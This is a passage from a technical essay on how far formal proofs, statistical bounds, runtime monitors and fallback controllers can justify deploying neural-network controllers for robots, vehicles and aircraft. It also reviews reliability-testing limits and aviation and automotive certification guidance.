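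The Robotarium bound covers 99.5% of single steps, which is much weaker than covering 99.5% of runs. The simulated tasks lasted up to 200 steps. If errors at different steps were independent, only $0.995^{200}$, or 37%, of 200-step runs would stay within the bound throughout. Without assuming independence, guaranteeing that 99% of these runs stay within the bound would require covering 99.995% of single steps, which would take about 60,000 samples.

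The bound is also too large for a worst-case proof. It is 0.198, in a measure that combines metres of position with radians of heading, while a Robotarium robot travels at most 0.0066 m in one 0.033 s step. Most of the measured error may have been in heading, but the enlarged model allows all of it to be in position, where it could move the robot 30 times as far per step as the controller can. Controllers could pass Akella and colleagues' simulated tests because random errors mostly cancel out over many steps, but an error that always pushed the robot towards an obstacle would make any of these controllers fail.

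A conformant model has several fitted numbers instead of one, and each of them reduces the guarantee. With $d$ fitted numbers and $N$ recorded runs, a new run lies within the model with an average probability of at least

$$1 - \frac{d}{N+1}.$$

In the confidence formula, $(1-e)^N$ becomes a sum of $d$ terms:

$$1 - \sum_{i=0}^{d-1} \binom{N}{i}\, e^i (1-e)^{N-i}.$$

For a pendulum model with five fitted numbers, Lützow and colleagues calculate that about 1,160 runs are needed to cover 98% of behaviour with 99.9999% confidence.

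They also used recordings from a real six-joint KUKA industrial arm. With 7 fitted numbers and 200 half-second recordings, the formula guarantees that the models will contain 96.5% of unseen recordings on average, and in tests they contained about 98%. The guarantee applies to signals that have passed through a smoothing filter, so it doesn't cover short jolts that the filter removes.

The brake study shows that a small data set gives only a weak guarantee. Lützow and colleagues fitted six numbers to six braking runs on a test bench, and the resulting sets also contained two further runs under other conditions. But the guaranteed average coverage is only $1 - 6/7$, or 14%. A 95% guarantee would take 119 runs. Lützow and colleagues acknowledge that useful guarantees would need many more tests and more varied commands.

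### Conformal prediction for whole runs

To make a statement about whole runs, an engineer can give each run a single score. A common choice is the largest prediction error at any time $t$, divided by a scale $\sigma_t$ that allows for errors that grow over time:

$$s = \max_t \frac{|x_t - \hat x_t|}{\sigma_t}.$$

Here $\hat x_t$ is the predicted state, and the engineer sets the scales $\sigma_t$ beforehand on separate data. Conformal prediction turns such scores into a guarantee. If a new run comes from the same source as 200 calibration runs, its score is equally likely to take any of the 201 places when all the scores are sorted. It is therefore no larger than the 191st smallest calibration score, $q$, with probability at least 191/201, or just over 95%. When the new score is at most $q$, the run stays within $\hat x_t \pm q\,\sigma_t$ at every time. If that tube contains no unsafe state,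 the run is safe with probability at least 95%.

The argument holds for any shape of error distribution, and Geng and colleagues used it for the racing car's perception errors. But very high probabilities require many runs. For a guarantee of 99.9999%, at least 999,999 calibration runs are needed, and with only that many, every run must stay within the bound.

The 95% is also an average over possible calibration sets, and an unlucky set gives less. In one comparison on the simulated quadrotor, Lützow and colleagues used 200 runs for each method. Fitting the model to all of them guaranteed 90% coverage with 86% confidence. Fitting to most of them and calibrating on the other 12 gave only 72% confidence, and coverage fell below 90% in up to 12 of 50 repetitions. However, 12 calibration runs was the fewest that would match their own method's average guarantee. More would have raised the confidence,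 but would also have made the prediction sets larger if the engineer still used the highest score.

### When conditions change

Both kinds of statistical guarantee assume that future runs resemble the samples. Suppose a bound covers 99% of errors on dry roads but only half of those on wet roads, and all the samples came from dry roads. If a fifth of later driving is on wet roads, the bound covers $0.8 \times 0.99 + 0.2 \times 0.5$, or about 89%, of errors. The engineer could not predict this drop from the original samples.

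The controller alone can cause such a change. Akella and colleagues measured the model's error on randomly drawn commands, but a controller uses some commands more than others. If it often turns sharply and the model is least accurate in sharp turns, the bound will fail more often than calculated.

A controller verified in one simulator can fail in another. Curcio and colleagues trained neural quadrotor controllers in stages and verified each stage statistically, with at most a 1% chance of violation at 99% confidence. When they flew the first-stage controllers round a course of waypoints in a second simulator, both failed to complete it, and one crashed after overly aggressive manoeuvres. The final controllers, which had passed verification over a much larger region, completed the course in the second simulator and on a real drone.

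If engineers know how conditions will change, they can reweight the samples. For example, if wet roads make up 2% of the samples but will make up 20% of later driving, each wet-road sample gets ten times its original weight. Importance sampling and weighted conformal prediction use the same ratio of densities. Reweighting cannot help with conditions that never appear in the samples.

A safety margin requires less knowledge. If no event's probability differs by more than 4 percentage points between the old and new conditions, a bound with 99% coverage under the old conditions has at least 95% coverage under the new ones. But the 4-point limit is an assumption that engineers can seldom check in advance.

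Adaptive versions of conformal prediction widen the bound after each miss and narrow it slowly after successes. This restores the intended coverage over a long period, even if conditions keep drifting. These methods are useful for forecasting, but less useful where a single miss can cause a crash.

The remaining option is to measure again. In the brake study, Lützow and colleagues doubled a gain in the pressure controller and recorded one new braking run. Pressure rose faster than before, and the run left the old predicted set between 0.2 and 0.4 seconds. They then updated the uncertainty set $W$ to a new set $W'$ that had to contain the new run and satisfy

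$$W' \supseteq \lambda W, \qquad 0 \le \lambda \le 1.$$

A value of $\lambda = 1$ keeps all the old uncertainty, and $\lambda = 0$ discards the old data. With $\lambda = 0.99$, the allowance for torque error rose from 0.27 to 0.73. The new set is constructed to contain the new run, but one run gives almost no information about the next. Before new measurements exist, engineers can only widen the set by judgement, and Lützow and colleagues state that this gives no statistical guarantee.

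### Checking the model during operation

Instead of predicting every change in conditions, engineers can have the machine check its model as it runs. After each control period, a monitor tests whether

$$|x_{k+1} - f(x_k,u_k)| \le g(x_k,u_k).$$

If the measurements are correct and every test succeeds, the proof covers the run so far. If a test fails, the proof no longer applies.

ModelPlex is a method for deriving such tests from a proof. It uses differential dynamic logic, the logic behind the unlimited-time proofs for cruise controllers mentioned earlier. It starts from a logical formula that asks whether the model could have moved from the previous measured state to the current one. It then simplifies the formula, with a proof for each step, until only arithmetic remains that a small computer can evaluate in time. For a car with speed $v$ and commanded acceleration $a$ over a period $h$,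 the result might be

$$|v_{k+1} - v_k - a h| \le g \quad\text{and}\quad v_{k+1} \ge 0.$$

The proofs matter because an engineer who writes the test by hand may leave out a condition that the safety argument needs.

ModelPlex can also produce a test that checks the controller's command before it takes effect. The safety proof then covers every controller whose commands pass, so nobody has to analyse the neural network itself. A test of the plant's motion, however, can only detect an error after it has happened, so the machine needs enough room to recover.

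### Fallback controllers

The Simplex architecture, which dates from the 1990s, provides that recovery. It combines a capable but unverified controller (here the neural network), a simpler verified controller, and a switch. The verified controller has a safe region, a set of states from which it keeps the system safe. The switch lets the neural network act only if every state the system could reach after one more period is still in that region. Otherwise the verified controller takes over. If the system starts in the region, it stays there under either controller, as long as the model's error stays within the allowance.

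For example, suppose a vehicle drives at 10 m/s towards an obstacle, and its fallback is to brake at 5 m/s². The control period is 0.1 s, and the network can accelerate the vehicle at no more than 2 m/s². In the worst case, the vehicle covers 1.01 m during the next period and reaches 10.2 m/s. It then needs $10.2^2/(2\times 5) = 10.40$ m to stop. The switch may therefore leave the network in control only if the obstacle is at least 11.41 m away.

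The fallback's proof also depends on a model. If the road is wet and the brakes achieve only 4 m/s², the vehicle needs 13.0 m to stop but has 10.4 m, so it hits the obstacle at about 4.6 m/s even though the switch worked as designed. A switching distance of 14.0 m would prevent the crash, but it would also take control from the network earlier on dry roads.

Fallback controllers are often linear because engineers can certify them mathematically. One common certificate is an ellipsoid $x^\top P x \le 1$ on which $x^\top P x$ falls at every step, so the state cannot leave. Curcio and colleagues built a linear quadrotor controller with such a certificate, using a model that left out nonlinear effects and wind. On the real drone, it failed when they switched on a powerful fan, while their neural controllers finished the course. Switching to the certified controller in that wind would probably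 have made things worse. Engineers need to test a fallback under the conditions that trigger it, which are usually those its model describes least well.

### False alarms and faults the monitor misses

A monitor whose bound covers 99.5% of steps may raise a false alarm on the other 0.5% during normal operation. At the Robotarium's rate of one step every 0.033 s, that would be a false alarm about every 6.6 s, often enough that an operator would soon switch the monitor off.

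Requiring three failed tests in a row before raising an alarm reduces false alarms. If errors at different steps were independent, false alarms would then come about 73 hours apart. In practice, a gust or a patch of rough floor affects several steps in a row, so false alarms would come more often. The rule also delays every real alarm by two steps. A wider bound reduces false alarms without this delay, but it misses more real faults.

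Some faults stay within any usable bound, so the monitor misses them. If a position sensor is wrong by a constant 0.3 m, every measured movement agrees with the model, although the vehicle is 0.3 m closer to the wall than the sensor reports. Slow drift can also go undetected: if the monitor allows an error of 0.01 m per step, an estimate that drifts by 0.009 m per step passes every test and is 0.9 m wrong after 100 steps. Detecting such faults requires a second, independent measurement of the same quantity.

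The monitor may also fail to detect a weakness until it matters. In the wet-road example, the vehicle's motion fits the model until it brakes hard, because nothing before that depends on the maximum braking force. The alarm then comes too late to use, but a brief brake test earlier in the drive could reveal the problem. Finally, the monitor tests only quantities that the model contains. If the model has no pedestrians and one steps out, the car can pass every test until the collision.

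### Why better coverage can make a proof fail

A larger allowance for model error covers more of reality, but it also enlarges the reachable set. Take the closed loop

$$x_{k+1} = 0.9\,x_k + w_k, \qquad |w_k| \le g.$$

If $|x_k|$ is at most $r_k$, then $|x_{k+1}|$ is at most $r_{k+1} = 0.9\,r_k + g$. From a start at zero, this limit grows towards the value at which it no longer changes:

$$r = 0.9\,r + g \quad\Rightarrow\quad r = 10g.$$

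Doubling the allowance doubles the reachable set. If safety requires $|x| \le 0.15$, the proof succeeds for $g = 0.01$ and fails for $g = 0.02$. The verifier is correct in the second case, because a constant error of 0.02 would push the state towards 0.2. If the controller corrects more slowly, so that 0.9 becomes 0.99, the limit rises to $100g$.

Nonlinear plants can react more sharply. Suppose the verifier must add an approximation error of $0.1\,r_k^2$ at each step, so that $r_{k+1} = 0.9\,r_k + 0.1\,r_k^2 + g$.

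| Allowance $g$ | Limit for the linear loop | Limit with approximation error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 0.05 | 0.053 |
| 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.113 |
| 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.276 |
| 0.03 | 0.30 | none |

Doubling $g$ from 0.01 to 0.02 makes the set about 2.5 times as wide. When $g$ is above 0.025, the approximation error grows faster than the controller can shrink the set, so the computed set expands without limit.

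With the method Lützow and colleagues used on the KUKA arm, they could not both include uncertainty in the motor torques and predict several steps ahead. When a model included this uncertainty, the error bounds diverged over several steps, because friction in the joints changes very steeply near zero speed. They therefore left the torque uncertainty out of the models they used for multi-step predictions.

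A bound on model error that varies with the state helps, because the verifier then adds a large error only where the model is poor. A constant bound has to be set to the largest error everywhere. Better physical equations also help, since they reduce the error itself.

A monitor can make a smaller allowance acceptable. Suppose the neural network controls the linear loop above, the limit is still 0.15, and the machine's errors are usually below 0.01 but can reach 0.06. A proof for the network alone would have to allow 0.06 and would fail, because the state could approach 0.6. With errors up to 0.01, however, the network keeps the state within 0.1. The first larger error can move it to at most $0.9 \times 0.1 + 0.06 = 0.15$, which is still safe. The monitor detects the error and hands over to a fallback that corrects harder:

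$$x_{k+1} = 0.5\,x_k + w_k.$$

The next state is at most $0.075 + 0.06 = 0.135$, and later states stay below that. The combined system is therefore safe for errors four times as large as the 0.015 that the network alone can tolerate. The network may take over again once the state is back within 0.1 and the errors are small. If the fallback slows or stops the machine, each handover interrupts the machine's task, so switching works well only if large errors are rare.

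## What evidence would justify deployment?

Monitors and fallback controllers limit the damage when a model is wrong, but someone still has to decide whether the machine is safe enough to use. A proof supports that decision only if five premises hold, and each needs its own evidence.

| Premise | Evidence that supports it | Observation that would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| The specification captures the hazard. | A hazard analysis that links every known way of causing harm to a rule | Harm in a run that obeyed every rule |
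| Operation stays within the initial set and disturbance set. | Operating records, limits on where and when the machine may run, and a monitor | A start or a gust outside the sets |
| The model covers the plant and sensors. | Measurements on the real machine, including trials with sensor faults | A movement or sensor reading that the model does not allow |
| The running code matches the verified network. | A proved limit on the difference in output, timing measurements and a record of the build | An output beyond the limit, or a missed deadline |
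| The verifier is right. | A proof certificate, or a second proof from a tool with separate code | A run of the model that violates the "proved" property |

The racing car's lost laser rays showed that the premise about the model was false. A gap in the specification is easier to overlook than a false premise about the model. In the quadrotor benchmark, for example, the requirement covers only altitude, so a drone that held its altitude while drifting into a building would satisfy it.

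Engineers can come close to settling the premises about the code and the verifier, because these concern programs and numbers. The other three are claims about the world, so a single observation can refute them, but they can't be proved by observation, however much of it there is.

If $d_i$ is the probability that premise $i$ is false, then

$$P(\text{at least one premise is false}) \;\le\; d_1 + d_2 + d_3 + d_4 + d_5.$$

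If each of five premises has a 2% chance of being false, the chance that at least one is false is at most 10%, even if the doubts are related. A false premise removes the guarantee, though it does not always lead to an accident.

### Why testing alone rarely suffices

In aviation, the permitted rate of a failure depends on its effect. Guidance for large aeroplanes gives a target for each category. The effect also determines the design assurance level (DAL), which sets how rigorously developers must work. By the bound for tests without failures given earlier, 95% confidence requires about 3 divided by the target rate:

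| Worst effect of a failure | DAL | Target per flight hour | Failure-free hours needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | A | 1 in a billion | 3 billion |
| Hazardous | B | 1 in 10 million | 30 million |
| Major | C | 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 |
| Minor | D | 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 |

Three billion hours is about 340,000 years of continuous flight. A thousand aircraft flying ten hours a day would take about 820 years to accumulate that many hours, and a single failure in that time would raise the requirement to 4.7 billion. Testing can support a claim at level C or D, but not at level A. For ordinary software, aviation authorities therefore assess how the developers specified, wrote and checked the program instead of asking for a measured failure rate.

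*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) makes the classic case that testing cannot feasibly establish the very low failure rates life-critical software needs. It also shows that running several separately written programs in parallel does not solve the problem. If two programs each fail once in 100,000 hours, and their failures are independent, both fail in the same hour only once in 10 billion hours. But showing independence would take as much testing as showing the low failure rate directly.

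Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993). Suppose an assessor starts with no opinion about the failure rate, and the program then runs for $t$ hours without failing. The probability that it survives another $s$ hours is

$$\frac{t}{t+s}.$$

After 1,000 good hours, the chance of another 1,000 is only 50%.

Cars have a less demanding target, but showing that they meet it still requires long test distances. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, RAND Corporation, 2016) starts from the US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Self-driving cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that their rate is no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. Estimating the rate to within 20% would require about 96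 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles at the human rate.

Waymo had driven more than 20 million autonomous miles by 2020, according to *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020), and it announced 100 million driverless miles in 2025. A large fleet can therefore cover such distances, but Waymo changes its software during that time. Miles driven with an old version count as evidence for the new one only if the change did not make the software worse, and showing that again requires an argument other than the mileage.

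Simulated miles are easy to accumulate, and Waymo had more than 10 billion of them by 2020. They can reveal faults in the controller but cannot show how closely the simulator matches real driving.

### Combining a proof with operating experience

Neither a proof nor a test record is enough by itself, so an assessor may want to use both. Bayesian inference combines them by starting with a prior, which gives a probability for each possible failure rate, and updating it with the test results. The prior is hard to choose because few assessors can honestly give a probability for every possible rate.

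In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor states only the beliefs that the evidence supports. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) derives the prior that makes future success least likely among all priors consistent with those beliefs.

For example, suppose an assessor is 90% confident that all five premises hold, so that the controller cannot cause a catastrophic failure. The assessor says nothing about the remaining 10%. A fleet then makes a million one-hour flights without such a failure. Let $p = 0.9$ be the initial confidence, $k$ the number of past flights, $m$ the number of future flights and $x$ the failure probability per flight if a premise is false. The chance that all future flights succeed is at least

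$$\min_{x}\; \frac{p + (1-p)(1-x)^{k+m}}{p + (1-p)(1-x)^{k}}.$$

This is a limiting case of Salako and Muhammad's formula for tests without failures. When $m = k$, the minimum is $2\sqrt{p}/(1+\sqrt{p})$, or 97.4% here. It occurs at about 0.7 failures per million flights. At that rate, the system could have had no failures so far and still fail soon.

| Initial confidence in the premises | Worst-case chance of a failure in the next million flights, with no flight record | The same chance after a million good flights |
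|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 17% |
| 90% | 10% | 2.6% |
| 99% | 1% | 0.25% |
| 99.6% | 0.4% | 0.1% |

In the last row, the risk averages one failure per billion flights, which is the target for catastrophic failures. A fleet could realistically complete a million flights but not three billion. However, 99.6% confidence allows only 0.08% doubt about each premise, and I know of no accepted way to justify so little doubt about a sensor model.

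The flight record also guards against a false premise, since a million good flights rule out most of the large failure rates that a false premise could cause. But a single catastrophic failure caused by the controller would show that a premise is false, and the 90% confidence would drop to zero.

The calculation assumes that flights succeed or fail independently, that future flights resemble past ones and that nobody changes the controller. The assumption of independence matters most. A thousand drone flights over the same route in calm weather are closer to one test than to a thousand. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) warns that ignoring even slight correlation between failures can, in the worst case, lead to dangerously optimistic claims. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated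 Tests* (2022) shows that more successes can even lower an assessor's confidence when the other evidence is weak. A cautious assessor may take a long run of successes as a sign that the tests resemble each other rather than that failures are rare.

### What regulators accept

Aviation authorities accept proofs about ordinary software. Since 2011, a supplement called DO-333 has let developers replace some tests with formal analysis. Authorities give proof a smaller role for neural networks, and so far they mostly consider the network alone instead of the closed loop.

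The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published guidance for machine learning in March 2024. EASA regards formal methods as a promising way to show that a network is robust, though apparently limited to local evaluations. It expects them to be necessary for showing that a trained network kept its properties when it was converted into the deployed program, which supports the premise about the code. EASA also wants the system to monitor whether its inputs stay within the range for which the developers guarantee its performance, which supports the premise about operating conditions.

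Developers must also give a bound on how much worse the network may do on new data than on its training data. One formula that EASA cites for $N$ training samples is

$$\text{gap} \;<\; \sqrt{\frac{d \ln(2N/d) + \ln(1/\delta)}{N}},$$

where $d$ measures the complexity of the family of networks and $\delta$ is the permitted chance that the bound is wrong. With $d = 2{,}000$, a million samples and $\delta = 0.05$, the error rate could be 12 percentage points higher than in training. EASA acknowledges that such bounds are often too loose for neural networks. For a network with few inputs, a proof can do better. In a talk hosted by MathWorks, Collins Aerospace describes dividing the input space into regions and using formal verification to show that the network's error stays below a threshold throughout each one.

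EASA and Collins Aerospace tried formal methods on a network that estimates how long a mechanical bearing will last. Their *IPC Project ForMuLA* (2023) reports that the methods could assess stability and robustness, but that the tools need further work before they can handle larger networks.

The guidance limits which learned controllers EASA will accept. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* (Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer) reports that EASA will at first accept no learned components at levels A or B, and at other levels only those trained by supervised learning, in which the network learns from examples with known answers. EASA (2026) proposed a new version in June that also covers reinforcement learning and operations without a human present. The consultation closed in August. EASA is also turning its principles into detailed specifications in response to the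 EU's AI Act.

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) works case by case. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe its agreement with Collins on how to certify a small neural network that recommends a cruising altitude. The network is at level D, and a pilot decides whether to follow its advice, so the agreement is weak evidence of what the FAA would require for a network that steers. The FAA wants evidence about the deployed network itself, such as its expected error and its sensitivity to small input changes. A proof could supply some of this evidence, but Bezzecchi and colleagues do not list a proof as a requirement.

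A joint standard, SAE ARP6983 / EUROCAE ED-324, is meant to bring the two approaches together. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a committee presentation, limits the first edition to supervised learning and to levels C and below, and gives June 2026 as the planned publication date. EUROCAE's *WG-114*, the committee's official page, still lists the standard as a draft, with a target date of 31 December 2026. An analysis of what reinforcement learning would require is due in June 2027. All twelve of the racing car's controllers were trained by reinforcement learning, so the first edition would not cover controllers like them, even with a proof. Ribeiro, Tseremoglou and Santos also conclude that air transport has no adequate accepted way to show that such controllers comply.

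Research on level A has begun. In a report for the FAA that is not FAA policy, Paul, Prince and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System*, build a safety argument for a hypothetical system that keeps an aircraft on the runway's centre line after landing. Neural networks estimate the aircraft's position from camera images, and a conventional autopilot steers. The argument has to establish three properties:

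- Intent: the specified behaviour is what the people who need the system want.
- Correctness: the system does what the specification says under foreseeable conditions.
- Innocuity: nothing else in the system causes unacceptable harm.

Paul and colleagues accept that a network will sometimes be wrong, so they use three cameras and require an alarm when all three position estimates disagree for ten cycles in a row. This protects against unrelated errors. If glare or worn paint caused the same error in all three networks, their estimates would agree and no alarm would sound. One of the report's open questions is how to quantify a network's failure probability, as engineers do for a sensor.

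ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, extends existing road vehicle safety standards to AI components. UL 4600, first published in 2020, covers autonomous products as a whole. Both rely on a safety case, a structured argument with evidence for each claim. A developer can use a proof as evidence, but neither document requires one.

### Neural controllers in the field

Engineers already use neural controllers on real machines, mostly where a failure would not kill anyone. The published evidence consists of trials.

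*Learning Robust Perceptive Locomotion for Quadrupedal Robots in the Wild* (Miki, Lee and colleagues, 2022) describes a network trained in simulation to walk the four-legged robot ANYmal over rough ground. The robot completed a 2.2 km mountain hike without falling. If falls occur at a constant rate, this rules out only rates above about 1.4 per kilometre. The network's design is more informative than the distance, because the network has memory and learned to rely on what the robot senses through its legs when its map of the terrain is wrong. Ivanov and colleagues had suggested memory as a remedy for the racing car's lost laser rays.

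*Champion-Level Drone Racing Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues, 2023) reports that the racing drone Swift won 15 of 25 races against three human champions. To make the simulator more realistic, the researchers measured the simulator's errors on real flights and added them to the training. Of Swift's ten losses, four followed a collision with the opponent and four a collision with a gate. The result is excellent evidence that Swift is fast, but crashing in about a third of races would be unacceptable in almost any other use.

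In October 2025, a neural network turned the small satellite InnoCube to a chosen orientation in orbit. *LeLaR* (Djebko, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) describes repeated manoeuvres, compares the network with the satellite's conventional controller and discusses how the real satellite differed from the simulation. None of the three papers offers a closed-loop proof, although a satellite's rotation would be a good candidate for one because it follows well-known equations with few variables.

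### How central should proof be?

Supporters of proof can point to the arithmetic above, which shows that tests cannot establish a rate of one failure in a billion hours. Most of the evidence for such a rate therefore has to come from something other than statistics. Tests can also miss failures, as with the collision-avoidance networks, where the backward search quickly found collisions too rare for random simulation to reveal reliably.

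A proof's assumptions are also precise enough to check. When the racing car crashed, Ivanov and colleagues could name the assumption that had failed. When developers retrain a network, its operating record no longer fully applies, but a verifier can analyse the new version within seconds or days. Manganaris and colleagues add that formal specifications can express long and complex requirements that cannot be written concisely as a reward function, and that training on rewards alone can produce unwanted behaviour.

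The opposing view is that most of the remaining risk lies outside the model. In the racing car trials, verified controllers had no clear advantage once the comparison accounted for the training algorithm. Proofs also favour small networks with few inputs, and a network that reads only a few laser rays may be easier to verify but worse at recognising a faulty scan. For a car in a city, nobody can write down every hazard or model every pedestrian. On this view, engineers should spend their time on measurements, varied training conditions and monitoring. A Collins engineer quoted in Autonomy Global's *Certifying the Future* takes a related position, saying that the company verifies a feature by its behaviour and its effect on safety, whatever technology it uses.

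The disagreement is largely about which premises are most doubtful. Suppose the doubt about the model is 6% and the doubt about each of the other four premises is 1%. A perfect verifier would reduce the total from 10% to 9%, while better measurements that halved the doubt about the model would reduce it to 7%. But without any proof, there is also doubt about whether the controller is safe even in the model, and that doubt was justified for the collision-avoidance networks.

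Formal proof should be central to the case for deployment where the physics is simple, the sensors are reliable and failures are rare but catastrophic, as in satellite control or aircraft collision avoidance. For a camera-guided car in traffic, proof is more useful for parts of the system, such as a braking fallback, than as the main argument for deploying the whole system.

### A study that would measure the relation

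No published experiment shows how well a proof predicts a controller's behaviour on hardware. The racing car study came closest, but it had only twelve controllers and mixed two training algorithms. A better study could use the same kind of car, which is cheap and survives most crashes.

The researchers would train several hundred controllers with the same algorithm, network size and reward, changing only the random numbers used in training. They would run the same verifier on each, with the same time limit. They would set the required distance from the walls so that about half the controllers pass, because if nearly all passed, there would be too few unverified controllers for comparison. They would then pair each verified controller with an unverified one that did equally well in simulation. Controllers that the verifier showed to be unsafe would form a separate group, and those on which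 it crashed would form another.

The number of controllers matters more than the number of runs. Suppose unverified controllers fail in 20% of runs and verified ones in 10%. If all runs were independent, about 200 per group would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. But runs of the same controller tend to have the same result. With $r$ runs per controller and a correlation $\rho$ between them, the required number grows by the factor

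$$1 + (r-1)\rho.$$

The DDPG controllers' results with exposed surfaces imply a correlation of about 0.5. At that value:

| Runs per controller | Controllers per group | Total runs in both groups |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 118 | about 1,180 |
| 10 | 108 | about 2,160 |

Halving the number of runs per controller requires only ten more controllers in each group. At two minutes each, 1,180 runs would take about 40 hours. One of the original proofs needed 53 hours of computation. At that rate, verifying 236 controllers would take about five days on 100 processors, and verifying the larger pool from which the pairs are drawn would take proportionally longer.

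Each controller would drive under normal conditions and with injected faults, such as lost laser rays, a delay of one control period, a steering offset or a slippery floor. The faults would increase in steps from levels the proof allows to levels well beyond them. A computer would randomize the order, and the people handling the car would not know which controllers had proofs. An external camera system would measure the distance to the walls, so that the trials tested the proved property and did not only count collisions. The car would also record every violation of the model's assumptions so that researchers could trace each failure to a violated assumption.

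The researchers should publish their hypotheses, exclusion rules and analysis plan before the first run, so that no one can choose the most convenient way to group the results afterwards.

Matching cannot remove every difference between the groups, so a second experiment should use random assignment. The researchers would divide new controllers into batches of ten. In half the batches, chosen at random, they would select the controller with the largest proved margin. In the other half, they would select the one with the best worst-case result in simulation. Both methods would use the same amount of computing time. If the controllers selected by proof failed less often than those selected by simulation under faults the proof did not cover, verification would help predict robustness beyond the model. If they did better only under faults the proof covered, engineers would have good reason to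 rely on the proof within its assumptions and look for other evidence outside them.
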